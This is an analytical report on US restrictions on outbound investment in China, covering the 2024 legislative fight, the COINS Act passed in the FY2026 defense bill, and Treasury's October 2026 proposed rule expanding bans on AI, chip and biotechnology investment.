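Semafor's *Restrictions on US investment in China may find spot in upcoming funding* (2024) reported that Jeffries was protesting the defense bill's limits on transgender health care. He does not seem to have objected to the investment rules themselves. His office told Semafor only that "nothing is agreed to until everything is agreed to." Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee and a longtime supporter of outbound investment rules, pressed Jeffries's office to put the rules in the next spending bill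 instead.

Accounts differ on whether McHenry or Jeffries was to blame for the failure. McHenry was the main obstacle in 2023, and the long negotiations with him in 2024 left little time before the session ended. But Semafor later reported that leaders overrode his "sustained opposition" to add the measure to the defense bill, so Jeffries was more directly responsible for the measure's removal in December 2024.

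Leaders of both parties included the investment rules in the 1,500-page spending bill they released on December 17. The agreement collapsed within days, as Republicans came under pressure to make the bill much smaller. Johnson cut hundreds of pages from the bill, including the investment rules and several unrelated telecommunications measures. The House approved a shorter bill on December 20. Communications Daily's *House Approves Revised CR Proposal; Telecom Bills Not Restored* (2024) quotes DeLauro complaining that the Republicans had "caved at the last minute" to Elon Musk.

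Musk had helped lead the online opposition to the original bill, and DeLauro suggested that he might have done so to get rid of the investment rules. In her *Letter from RM DeLauro to Congressional Leadership* (2024), she wrote that he "may have sought" to upend the agreement "to protect his wallet". She pointed to his extensive investments in China, where his car company, Tesla, has a large factory. Musk responded that she "needs to be expelled from Congress!", according to Reuters' *House Democrat says Republicans protecting President Elect Elon Musk's Chinese investments*.

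DeLauro's charge may be true, but the public evidence for it is weak. She showed that Musk had a financial interest in China and opposed the spending bill, but not that the investment rules were his reason. The December 16 draft did not cover car manufacturing as such, so it would probably have affected Tesla mainly through any AI or chip work it did in China.

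## What became law in 2025 and how Treasury proposes to apply it

When Congress passed a law in December 2025, McCaul no longer chaired Foreign Affairs and McHenry had left Congress. Members debated several bills that year, including the FIGHT China Act in the Senate, according to WireScreen's *The COINS Act and the New Era of Outbound Investment Controls*. They settled on a revised COINS Act, which has the same name and much the same structure as Barr's December 2024 draft.

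Supporters again attached the measure to the annual defense bill, and this time it stayed in. The House passed the bill in the second week of December 2025. The law firm Covington (2025) wrote that the investment rules would codify Treasury's existing program and "modestly expand" it. On December 17, Senators Cornyn, Catherine Cortez Masto (D-Nevada) and Tim Scott (R-South Carolina), who chairs the Banking Committee, also introduced a separate COINS Act, according to We Vote Project's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025*. President Trump signed the defense bill the next day, which made their bill redundant.

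In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, credits the House Select Committee on China with starting the process that led to the law.

### The law's main terms

The COINS Act covers the same five sectors as McCaul's bill, but it does not ban investment in any of them. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), Treasury "may" prohibit investments in technologies it designates. It must issue rules within 450 days, by March 13, 2027, that require investors to report deals within 30 days of completion. A future Treasury secretary who disliked the program could therefore legally ban nothing and only require investors to report their deals in designated technologies.

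The definitions in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589* list six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". Treasury's proposed rule leaves out Venezuela, probably because US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. The countries other than China seemed unimportant when McCaul proposed including some of them, because sanctions already blocked most American investment there. Russia may now matter more. Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal with President Vladimir Putin, days before Treasury published its proposal, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, Associated Press, 2026).

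The Congressional Research Service found that the law covers largely the same kinds of deals as Treasury's current program. The law goes further in two ways. It can cover companies under the "direction or control" of Chinese entities, even if Chinese owners hold less than half the shares. It also covers Americans who direct a foreign company's reportable deals, while the current program covers them only if the deal would be illegal for an American.

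The law leaves out the provisions on joint research, supply and services that had set McCaul's bill apart. An American's advice to a Chinese chip start-up, without buying a stake or forming a joint venture, is not on the law's list of covered deals. Treasury can add transactions that contribute to a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, but it must first consult Congress and take public comments.

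The law's exceptions include securities traded on any exchange, passive stakes in funds below a limit set by Treasury, ordinary banking services, and deals completed before December 18, 2025. Treasury may also exempt deals below a size it chooses. An American can still buy a Chinese owner's entire stake in a business outside the listed countries, which sends money to the Chinese owner but ends that owner's involvement.

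Barr got less on sanctions than his earlier bill sought. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, the president may stop Americans from investing in companies with significant operations in China's defense or surveillance sectors, or from buying significant amounts of their stock or debt. This is much weaker than full blocking sanctions. It probably adds little to the president's power, since Trump had already used IEEPA in 2020 to restrict investment in Chinese military companies.

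A stronger provision requires Americans to sell their interests in companies on Treasury's list of Chinese military companies, as Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) explains. The law also addresses Pottinger's complaint that the list was too short by requiring the president to report every two years on whether companies on several other US blacklists belong on it. Like Barr's proposed yearly explanations, these reports would not force a decision.

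The table compares the law with McCaul's bill.

| | McCaul–Meeks bill | COINS Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sectors | Semiconductors, AI, quantum, hypersonics, high-performance computing | The same five, and Treasury can add others |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four, plus Cuba and Venezuela |
| Legal basis | A permanent law using IEEPA's powers | The Defense Production Act, for seven years |
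| Agency in charge | Any agency the president chooses | Treasury |
| Investment bans | Mandatory for technologies on the president's first list | Optional |
| Publicly traded securities | Exempt | Exempt from the technology rules, but Americans must sell securities of listed Chinese military companies |
| Existing holdings | No forced sales | No forced sales, except of interests in those listed companies |
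| Sanctions on named companies | None | The president may bar investment in Chinese defense and surveillance companies |

Harrell had wanted a statute to make the restrictions permanent. The COINS Act does not depend on a declared emergency, but it lasts only seven years, expiring in December 2032 unless Congress extends it. The law preserves the president's powers under IEEPA, so a president could still restrict investment by order after the Act expires.

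The law authorizes $150 million a year for two years, six times the annual amount in McCaul's bill. Congress still has to appropriate the money.

The law also gives McCaul's former committee, Foreign Affairs, a larger role than the December 2024 draft did, because the Treasury and Commerce secretaries or their deputies must now testify to it as well. The chair and senior minority member of any of the main oversight committees can jointly ask Treasury whether a technology should be added to the banned or reportable list, and Treasury must explain its answer in its annual report.

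### The current program's record

Treasury's 2024 rule still applies to investors until new regulations take effect. Treasury received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to its proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The notifications concerned investments in semiconductors and AI, and came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals.

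That is about 57 notifications a year, less than a fifth of the 318 Treasury had predicted. The total does not show whether the prediction was too high, investors avoided China, or they failed to report their deals. Treasury wrote that it had been "closely monitoring" unreported or potentially illegal investments, but gave no count of them.

Little is known about enforcement so far. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026), an article on a news aggregator, describes a $200,000 fine in July 2026 against an American company that had failed to report its subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. If that account is right, Treasury was willing to pursue a very small investment and to fine the company more than twice the amount invested.

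### What Treasury proposed in October 2026

Treasury published its proposed rule on October 22, 2026, and comments close on December 7. The rule would not be retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). Treasury would keep applying the old regulations to deals made while they were in force.

The biggest change is in AI, where the proposal would ban investment in a Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system". Treasury uses the phrase because Trump prefers it to "artificial intelligence". It does not mean superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far more capable than people. Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

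Suppose a Chinese start-up trains an ordinary commercial model with 10^22 operations. Under the current rule, an American can invest without reporting it. If the start-up uses 10^24 operations, the American can still invest but has to report it. Under the proposal, both investments would be illegal.

Treasury would tighten the chip rules more selectively. Rhodium Group lists these new bans and reporting duties:

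- Investment would be illegal in high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that AI chips use), radiation-hardened chips, and inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, an older method of printing chips than the extreme ultraviolet kind the current rule names.
- The bans would also cover photonic chips and other optical parts that move data in AI data centers, and more work on compound semiconductors, which use materials such as silicon carbide instead of plain silicon.
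- Investors would have to report deals involving equipment for older kinds of chips, for testing and for the final stages of production. They would also have to report deals in the interconnects that link parts of a supercomputer.

Quantum technology leaves less to tighten, since the current program already bans nearly all of the investment it covers there.

Treasury also used its power to add a sector, biotechnology. The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make drugs, vaccines, biofuels, explosives or dangerous toxins, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), a law firm's summary. It would also cover brain-computer interfaces and biomanufacturing equipment, and Rhodium Group also lists gene sequencing, bioinformatics tools and laboratory automation. Most of these categories have no technical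 threshold, so the ban would seem to cover a company making an ordinary vaccine as well as one working on a novel toxin.

Treasury's proposal goes further on this point than McCaul's own bill, which did not cover biotechnology.

Treasury's proposal would expand the role of blacklists. If a Chinese company is on the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies or a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies, any deal that an investor would otherwise only have to report would be illegal. Because the proposal would ban investment in AI developers and the listed biotechnology work regardless, this change would mainly affect chips and supercomputing.

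The proposal would also make it harder for a Chinese company to escape the rules by moving. According to Rhodium Group, Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment by Benchmark, an American venture firm, in the AI start-up Manus after Manus moved its legal home from China to Singapore. Under the new definition, Treasury could consider where a company does most of its business, regardless of its stated headquarters. The definition would also cover many Chinese biotechnology companies registered in the Cayman Islands.

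Accounts differ on whether small deals would be exempt. Wiseman and Tang report that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. But a trade publication article, Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), says direct investments in that field would have no small-deal exemption. The threshold may apply only to some kinds of investment. Purchases of publicly traded shares would remain exempt, as the law requires.

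### The case for and against the wider ban

Supporters mostly repeat McCaul's argument that money and know-how can do as much damage as exported technology. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

The argument for dropping the compute thresholds is newer. Rhodium Group attributes the change to a recognition that AI is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models. A ban without thresholds would also mean that investors no longer had to find out how much computation a Chinese start-up had used, which the start-up might not want to disclose. They would instead have to determine whether the company develops AI at all, which is often easier, but the ban would cover many more companies.

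In 2024, Treasury decided that covering all AI would cost too much. The new proposal would apparently stop an American from investing even in a company that builds the hotel chatbot, Harrell's example of a harmless product. Under the COINS Act, Treasury also "should" adopt the "least burdensome alternative" that meets its goals, as far as practicable. Treasury may be able to defend a flat ban under that standard, but it needs a better reason than the difficulty of choosing a threshold, since it could raise, lower or combine thresholds as the technology changes.

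The case for the biotechnology ban is more mixed. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee on China, praised the decision as a step toward making sure that companies research, develop and make Americans' medicines in the United States. That is mainly an argument about industry and supply chains, but the law lets Treasury add technologies that "enable the military, intelligence, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities" of a listed country. Toxins and some brain-computer interfaces fit that test easily, but it is harder to see how every Chinese company making vaccines or biofuels does. Treasury cites military and surveillance uses as well as supply chains, according to Wiley, so its legal case is broader than Moolenaar's.

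Treasury also has little evidence of its own about the investments it would newly ban. Investors have never had to report biotechnology deals as such, or deals with makers of smaller AI models for ordinary commercial use. Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to start by making biotechnology deals reportable, so that officials could learn where the risks were before banning anything. That order seems better, at least for drugs and vaccines, although investors could keep putting money into risky companies while Treasury collected the reports.

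Lawyers and business groups have focused on the rule's practical burdens. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, said it would require "more substantial compliance programs". American executives at foreign companies would have to report deals they knowingly direct if an American investor would have to report the same deals. Rhodium Group thinks this requirement could make foreign companies see American staff as a liability.

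Some US business groups have warned that foreign companies could take the market share that American companies give up in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rhodium Group sees the same problem in drugs, where European companies could keep buying into Chinese research after American companies had to stop. It expects the administration to press trading partners to adopt similar rules. If they don't, a US ban would still keep American advice and contacts out of Chinese companies, but European investors could supply much of the same help.
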